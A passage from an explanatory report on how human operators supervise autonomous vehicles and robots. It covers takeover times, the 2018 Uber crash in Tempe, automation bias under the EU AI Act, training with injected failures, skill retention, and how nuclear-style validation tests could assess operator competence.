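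The experiment shows how much time people use to prepare when nobody hurries them. It does not show how long an emergency takeover takes, because these drivers could presumably have acted sooner if they had needed to. A designer who allows three seconds because the average driver took over that quickly in an emergency test is relying on people to skip much of this preparation.

Remote operation adds delay. In *Teleoperation* (2019), Neumeier and colleagues had 28 people drive remotely in a simulator and found that a delay of about 300 milliseconds already made their driving worse. The yard operator only has to press a button, so the same delay would mean the truck travels another 1.5 metres, but it would not make the truck harder to control. Noticing the problem is probably a greater difficulty for the operator than the delay, because a person in an office cannot hear or feel the truck and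 sees only what the cameras cover.

Supervising several robots makes noticing harder. In *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Cummings and Mitchell (2008) studied how many drones one person could manage. Simple estimates compare how long a drone can be left alone with how long each interaction takes. Cummings and Mitchell added the time that drones spend waiting while the operator works out what is going on, finishes with another drone, or fails to notice that one needs attention. This lowered the estimated number of drones by up to 67 percent, mostly because of lost situation awareness. Even when the drones needed help only in exceptional cases, the estimate fell by 36 percent. These percentages come from simulations of particular drone missions, so they would not apply directly to trucks.

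Suppose one operator in the yard watches six trucks and looks at each truck's picture for two seconds in turn, so that every truck goes unwatched for ten seconds at a time. If a trailer comes into view at a random moment, there is a 58 percent chance that more than three seconds will pass before the operator looks at that picture. The operator would then have less than the median four seconds to respond. Waymo's remote assistants avoid this problem because they only answer requests.

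### Announced handovers and the ten-second rule

In an announced handover, the machine alerts the operator that it needs help and keeps working safely in the meantime. The main international rule on such handovers for cars is UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping systems that drive the car without constant supervision. It has been in force since January 2021, according to United Nations records. The maximum speed was originally 60 kilometres per hour. Amendments that took effect in January 2023 raised it to 130, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021).

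Under the regulation, as published by the automotive information service MarkLines, the system performs the driving task instead of the driver and must handle all situations, including failures. When the driver has to take over again, the system issues a "transition demand" and switches off anything the driver was watching on the car's own displays. If the driver does not respond, the car must bring itself to a stop. It must normally wait at least ten seconds after the demand begins before starting this manoeuvre, but may start sooner if there is a severe failure.

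The driver has these ten seconds only if the car can keep driving safely by itself, and at 130 kilometres per hour it travels about 360 metres in that time. The rule therefore depends on the system detecting its own difficulty early and still working well enough to continue. It also depends on the driver being awake and in the seat, which the car has to monitor.

The rule accounts for drivers who need more than ten seconds to get ready. Some of Eriksson and Stanton's drivers took more than twice that long, and in a real car the automatic stop would protect them. This is a good way to deal with the slowest drivers, although stopping in a motorway lane is also risky.

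In a silent failure, the car does not detect the problem, so it issues no demand to take over and does not slow down. The operator's time to intervene starts only when the hazard becomes visible. In the Volvo test-track experiment, this happened about three seconds before the car would have reached the obstacle. An assessor should therefore not accept a ten-second transition period as evidence that an operator can catch silent failures.

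### Fading attention

The time required also grows when attention fades. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from experiments in which the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a dial in small steps for two hours and report an occasional double step. A yard operator whose attention had faded would notice trailers more slowly and miss some completely, and a measurement of response times can easily leave out the missed ones.

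Some professional supervisors gain time by acting early, though this leads to some needless takeovers. Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026), in *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, cite a 2023 interview study of 26 safety drivers, who sit in automated test cars to catch mistakes. These drivers often steered, braked or took over before a failure had fully developed, because they had learned where the software was weak. Mukherjee and colleagues point out that such workarounds can also hide design flaws from manufacturers and regulators.

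### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had installed its own driving software in the car, a Volvo XC90, and employed an operator to sit in the driver's seat, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table combines the software's data with the recording from a camera inside the car, both from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

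| Seconds before impact | Driving software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "vehicle" and "other", ignoring her earlier movement after each change | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Changes the classification to "bicycle" | Looking down |
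| 1.5 | Changes it to "other" and plans to steer round her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Registers an emergency, then suppresses braking for one second without alerting the operator | Looking down |
| 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks back at the road |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Starts to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour. Uber had introduced the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. During that second, the company relied on the operator to deal with an emergency that the car had detected but not yet signaled, and the alert came too late for the operator to act on it.

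The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see the pedestrian and start to respond. To stop before reaching her, the operator would have had to brake within 1.9 seconds of the car coming out of a curve, or within 3.5 seconds of the sensors first detecting her. These estimates look slightly cautious, since the formula for the yard truck gives about 2.7 and 4.3 seconds from the same positions. But the lower end of the NTSB's range is close to the average takeover time in Zhang and colleagues' review, so even some attentive drivers might have braked too late to stop. Late braking would still have reduced the impact speed, and the investigators concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

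The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the console, where she had put the phone. Her longest look away lasted 26.5 seconds and came about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road.

More instruction about the software would probably not have helped. The operator had completed at least three weeks of training, which included practice with dummy pedestrians on a closed course, a written test and a driving test. She had driven the route 73 times with the automation on. The investigators ruled out her experience and her knowledge of the system as factors in the crash.

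Uber's supervision of its operators was weak. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two people to one, which left the remaining operator without a second person watching and with an extra task on a tablet. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the videos. Between April 2017 and February 2018, their checks identified 18 operators who had broken the ban on using phones. Nine lost their jobs and the other nine received further training. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed a video of the operator who later crashed.

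The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency. The 18 earlier cases support that wider explanation because they had already given the company reason to doubt that its operators were always watching.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. It also lowered its maximum test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour. At 25 miles per hour, an attentive operator on the straight road in Tempe would have had about six seconds to start braking after the curve.

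### When slower operation or automatic stopping is needed

Speed has a large effect on the yard truck too. The table uses the same 40 metres of visibility, the same brakes and the same operators.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Time available | Interventions that come too late | Time to travel 300 metres |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 5 m | 7 s | About 9% | 60 s |
| 4 m/s | 3.2 m | 9.2 s | About 2.4% | 75 s |
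| 3 m/s | 1.8 m | 12.7 s | About 0.3% | 100 s |

Slowing the truck from 5 to 4 metres per second would prevent nearly three quarters of the late interventions. The yard could do this immediately, without retraining anyone, but journeys would take 25 percent longer. If the truck mishandled 20 of every 1,000 encounters, as in the earlier example, and all 20 were like the trailer encounter, operators would intervene too late nearly twice per 1,000 encounters at 5 metres per second, and about once per 17,000 at 3 metres per second.

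The 0.3 percent figure is somewhat uncertain because it depends on the lognormal curve being accurate far into its tail. The yard would need about 1,000 trials without a late response to show from trials alone, with 95 percent confidence, that the true figure was no higher.

It also assumes that the operator is watching. Suppose that 5 percent of the time the operator is asleep, out of the room or looking at a phone for longer than 13 seconds. At 3 metres per second, about 5.3 percent of interventions would then be late, almost all because of those lapses. Slowing the truck further would help little with a lapse as long as the 26.5-second glance in Tempe. The yard would have to prevent such lapses, perhaps with shorter shifts and a camera that detects when the operator looks away, or stop relying on the operator for this hazard.

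Poor visibility can also make it impossible to rely on the operator. If the trailer stood just round a corner and came into view at 12 metres, a truck travelling at 5 metres per second would leave the operator 1.4 seconds, and more than 99 percent of interventions would come too late. The truck would have to slow to less than 1 metre per second to give the operator the same 12.7 seconds as before. Training could not make up that difference, so the truck needs a way to stop by itself.

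Running the robot more slowly is a reasonable solution when the operator can see hazards from far enough away, there is evidence that operators keep watching, and the work can be done at the lower speed. Otherwise, automatic stopping has to replace the operator as the main protection against those hazards. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission takes a similar approach. If a crew cannot finish a task in time, the plant may change the task, for example by adding people or storing tools beside the valve. If the crew still cannot finish in time, the plant has to use other protection, such as fire barriers and automatic sprinklers.

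The automatic stop has to work when the main software fails, so it cannot depend on how that software labels objects. A separate laser scanner could stop the truck for any solid object in its path, provided it could detect something as low as a flatbed.

The car in Tempe had a separate system of this kind, Volvo's automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it while its own software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These were the manufacturer's own simulations and they assumed perfect sensors, but in a British research centre's track test, a standard Volvo XC90 also either avoided the dummy pedestrian or slowed down considerably. After the crash,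 Uber solved the interference problem and left Volvo's system on.

Some robots cannot safely stop in the middle of a task. A surgical robot that freezes halfway through a cut may injure the patient, and a drone that shuts off its motors will fall. The manufacturer has to find a safe state that the robot can hold until even a slow operator can take over, such as hovering or keeping an instrument still outside the tissue. If no such state exists and a failure would leave the operator only a second or two to respond, the safety argument for that task cannot rely on the operator, however well trained.

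## Which training prepares operators to intervene, and how long it lasts

When operators have enough time to intervene, training can help them do so. But a course that raises their written test scores may have little effect on what they do when the yard truck drives steadily towards a trailer, and they may lose a skill within a few months.

### What each kind of training can change

| Training | What it can change | What it probably leaves unchanged |
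|---|---|---|
| Reading the manual | Knowledge of duties and known limits | Expectations that come from watching the robot succeed |
| Warnings about over-reliance | Knowledge that the tendency exists | Much of the tendency itself |
| Demonstrations of limits | Belief that a particular failure can happen, and knowledge of what it looks like | The habit of looking for it and the speed of the response |
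| Practice with injected failures, which trainers cause on purpose | Monitoring for that kind of failure, and the response to it | Behaviour towards other kinds of failure |
| Full simulation | Performance of the whole job, including dangerous events | Anything the simulator omits, such as the boredom of a long shift |
| Supervised service | Familiarity with the real site and equipment | The ability to catch failures that seldom happen |

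In the Volvo test-track experiment, drivers who had half an hour of training with videos hit the obstacle almost as often as those who had only read a manual, perhaps because hearing about a system's limit is different from having to deal with it. The groups were too small to rule out a modest benefit from the video training.

Supervised service is the most realistic training, but trainees get little practice at intervening when the robot is reliable. If the yard truck mishandles 20 of every 1,000 encounters, a trainee working beside an experienced colleague needs about 150 encounters for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. If the manufacturer reduces failures to two per 1,000, the trainee needs about 1,500. Repeatedly watching the truck stop correctly also encourages the trainee to over-estimate its reliability.

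*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* reports that people with more experience driving automated cars tend to take over faster. The review covers cars that normally ask the driver to take over, so its finding applies better to handovers the car announces than to failures that come without warning.

### Practice with injected failures

The best evidence for injecting failures comes from a laboratory at the Berlin Institute of Technology. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded, supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and suggested a repair.

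All the students first learned to find and manage faults by hand. The researchers then told them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half the students, the aid worked perfectly throughout training. For the others, it silently missed two of the ten faults, and an experimenter told them which faults they had detected.

In the 100-minute test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then silently missed the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80 percent failed to react before the system reached an extremely critical state, compared with 18 percent of those who had practised with failures. The students who had practised had also checked the system more often while everything seemed normal, at about 19 readings a minute compared with 14.

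When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, the two groups did about equally well, with 22 percent of the warned students and 18 percent of the others failing to react in time. The warned students seem to have learned from a single failure during the test what the others had learned in training. In a freight yard, a worker might die during that first failure, so operators should experience their first silent failure in training.

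The benefit of practice with missed alarms did not extend to wrong diagnoses. For the last fault of the test, the aid raised the alarm but gave a wrong diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it. Both groups had looked at only about 60 percent of the information they needed to check the aid's diagnoses.

An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper (2006), which Bahner and colleagues summarise, had the opposite pattern. The aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Trainees who experienced them later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they did not monitor the system more closely when the aid showed no alarm. The students in both experiments seem to have learned to distrust one function of the aid but kept trusting the other.

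A larger experiment supports this. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey had 88 students use a similar aid and warned them all to cross-check every diagnosis. The aid's first diagnosis was wrong for half of them, and its diagnosis at the end of the session was wrong for everyone. Nine of the 44 students who had not seen the aid fail before followed that last diagnosis, compared with two of the 44 who had.

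Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, five had looked at all the information that contradicted it, but four of these five seem not to have taken it in properly. A trainer who watches only whether trainees click on the right displays would miss this, but asking trainees afterwards what the displays showed could reveal it.

Because practice with one kind of failure helps little with others, Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include failures of every automated function. In the yard, trainees would need to practise with a low trailer that the truck ignores, a wrong turn, a frozen camera picture and an alarm set off by a puddle.

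The participants in these experiments were students who had known the system for a few days at most, and the groups in the 2008 experiment had only about a dozen people each. The test also came soon after the injected failure, within about two hours in the experiment by Reichenbach and colleagues, so it is unclear whether the benefit would last until a failure months later.

Trainers also have to decide how often to inject failures. A trainee needs several to practise on, but someone who sees the truck fail in every fifth encounter may begin to stop it at every opportunity. Telling trainees how often the truck fails in service probably helps, as does including plenty of encounters in which it behaves correctly.

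### Telling people about automation bias

Every participant in the 2008 and 2010 experiments received a warning, so neither experiment can show how much a warning helps. The warning may have made people somewhat more careful, but the experiments show that a warning can still leave most people unprepared for the first silent failure.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier research and reached a more pessimistic conclusion, that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". This is compatible with the Berlin results if "prevented" means eliminated, because practice with failures greatly reduced the errors it targeted, but some people still made them.

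The limits of warnings matter for the EU AI Act, which requires providers to enable the people overseeing a high-risk system to remain aware of automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe this is the first EU rule to name a cognitive bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the rule as a duty only to tell overseers that the bias exists.

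Under a stricter reading of Article 14, a provider should take measures that make automation bias less likely. The argument for this reading is that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, and that this requirement is meaningless if a provider never checks whether its awareness measures work.

The provider controls only some of the causes of automation bias. It designs the interface and writes the instructions, while the deployer controls how many trucks each operator watches and how tired they are by the end of a shift. The Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties. Laux and Ruschemeier think the deployer's obligation to assign competent and trained people could plausibly include a similar duty, at least for the causes that the deployer controls.

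Enforcement would be hard under either reading, because awareness is a state of mind and a single bad decision is rarely enough to prove automation bias. A court would probably have to rely on a psychologist's opinion of the conditions the overseer worked under. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to current research on how people work with AI. They mention testing each oversight arrangement for the bias as a possible "gold standard", but expect lawmakers and standards bodies to be reluctant to accept the cost.

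That cost may be less of an obstacle for robots than for the hiring and credit systems that the Act also covers. People often can't tell whether an AI system chose the right job candidates, so they also can't tell whether the overseer should have overruled it. When a truck is about to hit a trailer, the correct decision is obvious, and a trainer can stage this as often as necessary.

A warning can also make overseers doubt the system too much. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that a provider worried about compliance might encourage such doubt, leaving the deployer to bear the cost of needless corrections.

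### How robotic surgery sets a proficiency standard

A proficiency standard is a measured level of performance that a trainee must reach, however many hours it takes. Robotic surgery has one of the better-documented examples, the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery curriculum. In *Proficiency-based progression process training for fundamentals of robotic surgery curriculum development*, Satava and Gallagher explain that the first courses came from single institutions and reflected local needs, and that many used the manufacturer's teaching module. The new curriculum was meant to suit any surgical specialty and any make of robot.

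In *Proving the Effectiveness of the Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery (FRS) Skills Curriculum*, Satava, Stefanidis and colleagues based the benchmarks for trainees on the results of thirty experienced robotic surgeons. The surgeons repeated each of seven exercises until they stopped improving. Experts had agreed on the exercises, which included tying knots, suturing and cutting. The researchers averaged the surgeons' results, removed the outliers and used the new average as the level that trainees had to reach.

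They set the pass mark for the knowledge test in a similar way. The experts averaged 39.4 correct answers out of 44, so trainees needed 39. Trainees who fell short had to study the course again before starting the physical exercises.

A good standard also needs a consistent way of measuring performance. Pairs of trained raters scored videos of the surgical trainees with a checklist of specific errors, such as dropping the needle, and with a general rating scale for skill. Their agreement was 0.82 to 0.97 on the checklist, but only 0.40 to 0.67 on the rating scale.

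### What the surgical trials found

Satava and colleagues tested the curriculum in a randomized trial at 12 institutions. They assigned 123 inexperienced trainees to one of four groups. Three groups followed the curriculum, using either a physical model or one of two virtual-reality simulators, and the fourth took whatever robotic training its institution normally offered. Before and after training, each person used a real surgical robot to perform five tasks on poultry tissue. The raters did not know which group each trainee was in.

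Ninety-nine people finished. All four groups cut their errors by 47 to 55 percent, with no statistically significant difference between groups in errors or speed. After adjusting for experience and other characteristics, the researchers found advantages for some subgroups. For example, residents and fellows (doctors in specialist training) who had used the physical model made fewer errors than those in the comparison group.

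Satava and colleagues conclude that the curriculum is effective. Trainees did improve, but the trial is weak evidence that the curriculum works better than other training. Only four fellows trained on the physical model, and only two were in the comparison group. The comparison group was also hard to outperform, since nearly all the institutions gave it at least part of the robot manufacturer's curriculum. The trial did not track anyone's performance in the operating room.

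*Proficiency-based progression training for robotic surgery skills training* (2022) reports a smaller trial, PROVESA, with a clearer result. Thirty-six junior surgeons with no robotic experience learned to suture and tie knots, half by training towards a fixed benchmark and half through traditional training. Twelve of the 18 in the benchmark group reached the required level, compared with three of the 18 in the traditional group. Average errors fell from 18.3 to 8.9 in the benchmark group but hardly changed in the traditional group.

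The comparison somewhat favours benchmark training, because those trainees had practised towards the measure the researchers used to judge success. Still, the large drop in errors suggests that they learned something useful. A third of the benchmark trainees did not reach the benchmark. If the hospitals had issued certificates for completing a course, all 36 surgeons could have received one, including 21 who were below the standard.

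Both trials concern direct control. The Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery curriculum covers only robots that the surgeon controls completely, so it does not teach surgeons to notice when an autonomous function is about to make a mistake. To cover robots that perform part of an operation by themselves, the curriculum would need additional exercises, probably with deliberately introduced failures. Adding them would be the responsibility of SAGES, an American surgical society that has owned the curriculum since July 2025, according to ISE's *Robotic Surgery*.

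### Why hours and case counts are weak substitutes

Hours and case counts are popular because they are easy to record and hard to dispute, but they only measure how much opportunity someone has had to learn. The Patriot unit that completed its training events without meeting its performance objectives had that opportunity, as did the Uber operator in Tempe, who had driven the route 73 times.

Colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera, illustrates how weak the link between case count and performance can be. A common measure of a doctor's performance is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres and included only doctors who had each performed more than 2,000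 colonoscopies. The centres' detection rates still ranged from about 22 to 40 percent before they introduced AI. Differences between patients may explain some of this gap, but a case count alone would not have revealed it.

A minimum number of practice cases can still be a useful additional requirement, because it makes operators less likely to pass an exercise by luck.

For robots, the hazard sometimes provides a better benchmark than an expert average. A new robot may have no experts, and the people who have supervised it longest may be the most complacent. In the yard, the operator has seven seconds to respond to the trailer, so the benchmark could require 95 percent of responses to take less than seven seconds. If even the best operators cannot reach that level, the yard should slow the truck or install an automatic stop. Lowering the benchmark instead would make the training look successful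 without making anyone safer.

### What airline pilots keep and what they lose

Skills fade at different rates. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study in which researchers trained pilots to fly by instruments and then tested them after four months without flying. The pilots had largely kept their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but had become significantly worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

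Modern airline pilots fly often but leave much of the work to automation. To find out how this affects them, Casner and colleagues tested 16 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a Boeing 747 simulator at NASA. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the system that displays steering commands turned off.

The pilots handled the aircraft mostly soundly, if slightly out of practice, but their navigation without the flight computer was much worse. All but one made at least one significant error during the arrival, approach and missed approach. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the approach, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

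The researchers also disabled the warnings for instrument failures. When an altimeter began to lag, all 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong. But only 11 compared it with the other altimeters, and 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings failed, 15 pilots let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off.

Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors and set off more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots may keep their mental skills by actively following the automation, and may lose them if they set it and stop paying attention. The correlation fits that explanation, but mind-wandering could also have caused the errors directly, without any loss of skill. The study had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that flew by hand, so it cannot show how much skill anyone had lost.

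Pilots who said they practised instrument failures in their regular retraining performed no better than the others. One possible reason is that airlines practise the same few failures repeatedly, which would fit the narrow benefits in the Berlin experiments.

Refresher training should concentrate on recognising that the truck is not going to stop, because the yard operator may lose that skill but is unlikely to forget how to press a button. It should also vary the failures, because an operator who sees the same flatbed in the same place every time may remember only that scene.

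### Colonoscopy after the AI is switched off

The Polish study is well known as evidence that AI can erode a professional's skill. The four centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, then used it on some days and not on others. Budzyń and colleagues looked only at examinations done without AI, and compared those from the three months before the software was introduced with those from the three months after. Nineteen doctors performed the examinations.

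The detection rate fell from 28.4 percent of 795 examinations to 22.4 percent of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. They suspect that doctors who had become used to the AI were less motivated, focused and responsible without it. If so, the drop reflected a change in behaviour as much as a loss of skill, and that change could happen within weeks.

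Other factors may explain some of the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382, counting those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking. The largest drops were at the centres with the highest initial rates, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

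Another figure suggests that something besides deskilling was happening. Doctors using the AI in the later period found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, compared with 28.4 percent without AI a few months earlier. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment, but if the doctors had lost only their unaided skill, the AI should have brought the rate back to at least its old level. A change in patients or workload would explain why the later rates were low both with and without AI.

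*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling and calls the result an early signal. A newer study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), provides some evidence against deskilling. It followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it, and measured how often they found a growth of at least 5 millimetres.

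| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (more than 1,000 colonoscopies) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (100 to 1,000 colonoscopies) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better while they had the AI. After adjustment, neither group did significantly better or worse once the AI was removed than before it was introduced. The Norwegian study does not rule out a modest loss, since its results for experienced doctors are consistent with odds of detection up to 24 percent lower. In addition, three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

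These studies make deskilling a reasonable worry, but they do not establish that using AI for a few months causes it. The doctors moved the camera by hand and looked at the screen throughout, so they got more practice than a yard operator who mostly watches. Both studies depended on clinics recording results for every examination. An organisation that does not measure how its operators perform without help could not detect a decline.

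### When an update makes a correct mental model wrong

An operator who remembers everything from training can still misjudge the robot if it has changed since. Suppose a software update lets the yard truck recognise low trailers but makes it worse at recognising straps that hang from a container across the lane. An operator trained on the old version will stop the truck needlessly for low trailers and trust it to recognise the straps. Operators who learned the old weaknesses more thoroughly may find it harder to stop acting on them.

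Even a change that causes no new failures can reduce the time an operator has to intervene. The truck used to start braking 15 metres before an obstacle, so an operator who waited to see whether it braked had two seconds left to stop it. Suppose the update makes it brake at 10 metres to save time on each trip. The truck still stops safely when it recognises the obstacle, but an operator who waits to see whether it brakes now has only one second left. The engineers might describe this as a minor improvement and see no reason to tell the control room.

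Such changes are hard to predict in learned software, because retraining it on new examples to fix one problem can change its behaviour in unrelated situations. The manufacturer can run the old and new versions on the same recorded scenes and list every scene in which they differ in whether the truck stops or where it brakes. The trainer can use that list to decide what to teach, although it will miss any situation that nobody recorded.

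It is better to update all the trucks in the yard together, after the operators have trained on the new version. If only half the trucks run it, the operator has to keep two mental models and remember which version each truck runs.

### A rule for retraining

Scheduling refresher training by three triggers is better than holding it once a year. An annual course is easy to schedule, but it may come months after an update or long after a skill has faded. The numbers in the triggers below are illustrative, and each site would need to set its own.

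| Trigger | In the freight yard | Before the operator supervises alone again |
|---|---|---|
| Time without practice | Three months since the operator last dealt with a silent failure, real or staged | A simulator session with several kinds of failure |
| A change in the robot's behaviour | An update changes what the truck does in any recorded scene | A prediction test on the changed scenes, then practice with the new failures |
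| Poor results in service | The operator misses a real failure, or two of the last 12 staged ones | An investigation, then retraining if the cause was a lack of knowledge or skill |

The time trigger has to be measured from the last intervention rather than the last shift, because someone who watches the truck every day may go a year without having to stop it. MITRE's *The Doing* (2021), a review of research on skill retention, describes the same problem among soldiers, who must stay ready for tasks they may never perform for real.

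Three months is a cautious starting point, because pilots' mental skills had deteriorated after four months without flying. According to Casner and colleagues, American aviation rules let a pilot go almost two years without flying and still fly alone in good visibility, but only six months before losing the right to fly by instruments, which is more mentally demanding. The yard could test some operators after two months and others after four, then adjust the interval to fit the results.

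The change trigger should also apply when the yard changes something other than the software, such as the truck's speed, the cameras or the layout of the lanes. An update that changes nothing in the recorded scenes may need only a short notice.

A lower threshold for the third trigger catches more operators who need retraining, but it also retrains more who don't. The earlier example compared an operator who catches 90 percent of failures with a more reluctant colleague who catches 70 percent. If the yard retrains anyone who misses at least two of 12 staged failures, it will identify the reluctant operator about 92 percent of the time, but it will also retrain the better one about 34 percent of the time. With a threshold of three misses, those figures fall to about 75 and 11 percent. The lower threshold makes more sense in the yard because a few hours of unnecessary retraining does much less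 harm than a missed failure. A sudden rise in needless stops should also prompt a closer look, since the operator may have stopped trusting the truck after an update or a bad experience.

Investigation has to come before retraining, because poor results often have causes other than a lack of training. Uber gave further training to nine operators who had broken its ban on using phones, although they presumably knew about the ban. If an operator missed a trailer because of a phone, a blurred picture or five other trucks that needed watching, another course would reset the time since the last training without fixing the problem.

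## How to test competence under realistic pressure

A trainee who meets a proficiency standard has shown that they can stop the yard truck while a trainer watches and stages failures every few minutes. Stopping it near the end of a quiet night shift, with another truck's alarm sounding, is a different task, so a competence test should resemble a real shift. It also has to produce enough results to estimate how often operators will fail, since one good performance proves very little.

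Each trial in such a test presents one operator or crew with one staged hazard. A trial counts as a miss if they do not reach a safe outcome in time.

### The nuclear control-room model

Nuclear power has the most developed version of this test. Before a company puts a new control room into service, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission expects it to run an "integrated system validation". Crews handle staged events in a simulator while the company measures whether people, equipment and procedures together keep the plant safe. The commission's criteria, in a review guide called NUREG-0711, build on *Integrated System Validation* (O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, 1997). *Integrated System Validation* sets out four forms of validity that a test needs before anyone can infer real performance from it.

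The approach is still current. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The human factor in licensing and operating the next generation*, the regulator finalised a rule in 2026 that explicitly requires human factors engineering for advanced reactors.

NUREG-0711 concerns control room design, so a crew's failure in the simulator counts as evidence against the design. The same kind of test can provide evidence about operators if they have the robot, screens and training they will have at work. The assessor cannot tell from a failure alone whether the operator or the screen was at fault, and so also needs measurements that help explain it.

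### Choosing hazards and operators

The hazards in the test should come from the risk analysis. For a nuclear plant, the sample has to include every human action the analysis identifies as important, tasks that have caused trouble in the past, and situations in which people monitor automation that matters for safety. For the freight yard, the assessor would list every hazard that the safety argument relies on the operator to handle. The list might include a low trailer that the truck fails to respond to, a wrong turn towards a loading area, and a camera picture that freezes.

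Some hazards should fall outside the written procedures. The NRC's example is a broken tube in a steam generator when the radiation monitors that would normally reveal it have also failed. The remaining signs are slight changes in pressure and water level, which could have other causes, so the crew has to use its knowledge of the plant to work out what is wrong. The flatbed poses a similar problem for the yard operator because no alarm warns of it.

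Testers can easily choose hazards that make operators look good. The guide warns against relying too heavily on scenarios that are easy to stage, follow the textbook or are likely to end well. For example, a large box in the middle of a sunlit lane would meet all three descriptions.

Test participants should resemble the people who will do the job. NUREG-0711 calls for licensed operators with a realistic range of skill, experience and age, instead of instructors or engineers. It excludes members of the design organisation, people who took part in earlier evaluations, and crews that managers picked for their ability. It also calls for tests at both minimum and normal staffing.

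Aviation has adopted similar advice. GAMA's *Role and Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluations & Tests* (2025), voluntary guidance from an association of aircraft manufacturers, lists airline pilots first and the manufacturer's development test pilots last in its suggested order of participants for certification tests. It recommends including some pilots who have barely enough flying hours for the aircraft and, where practical, some with more than 3,000. The equivalent in the yard would be to test new recruits and the night shift as well as the supervisor who helped install the system.

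Participants need the same training as ordinary staff, without rehearsing the test scenarios. The nuclear guide also expects their performance to have levelled off before the test begins. That makes sense for judging a control room, but if the yard lets new operators work alone while they are still improving, its test should include some of them.

### Quiet hours and a silent failure

An operator will probably watch the screen throughout a ten-minute test, so the test should begin with a long uneventful period. Bainbridge's half-hour figure for visual attention suggests that this period should last well over 30 minutes. NUREG-0711 includes a related condition, a sudden rise in the number of signals after a period with few.

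In the yard, each session could last four hours on a copy of the real console. The simulated trucks would make their rounds correctly until one failed to recognise a trailer. The time of the failure should vary between sessions, and some sessions should have no failure, so that operators cannot conclude near the end that one must be coming.

Test staff can unintentionally warn participants that a hazard is coming. Someone who knows the trailer is about to appear may stop talking or glance at the screen. A computer should therefore trigger the hazard at a time unknown to the staff member in the room. All participants should hear the same instructions beforehand.

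This design takes 240 hours of operators' time for 60 trials, because each session includes only one failure. Staging several failures per session would take less time, but operators behave differently once they have seen one, as the warned students in the Berlin experiment did. The assessor could stage two failures in a session but should report them separately and give most weight to the first.

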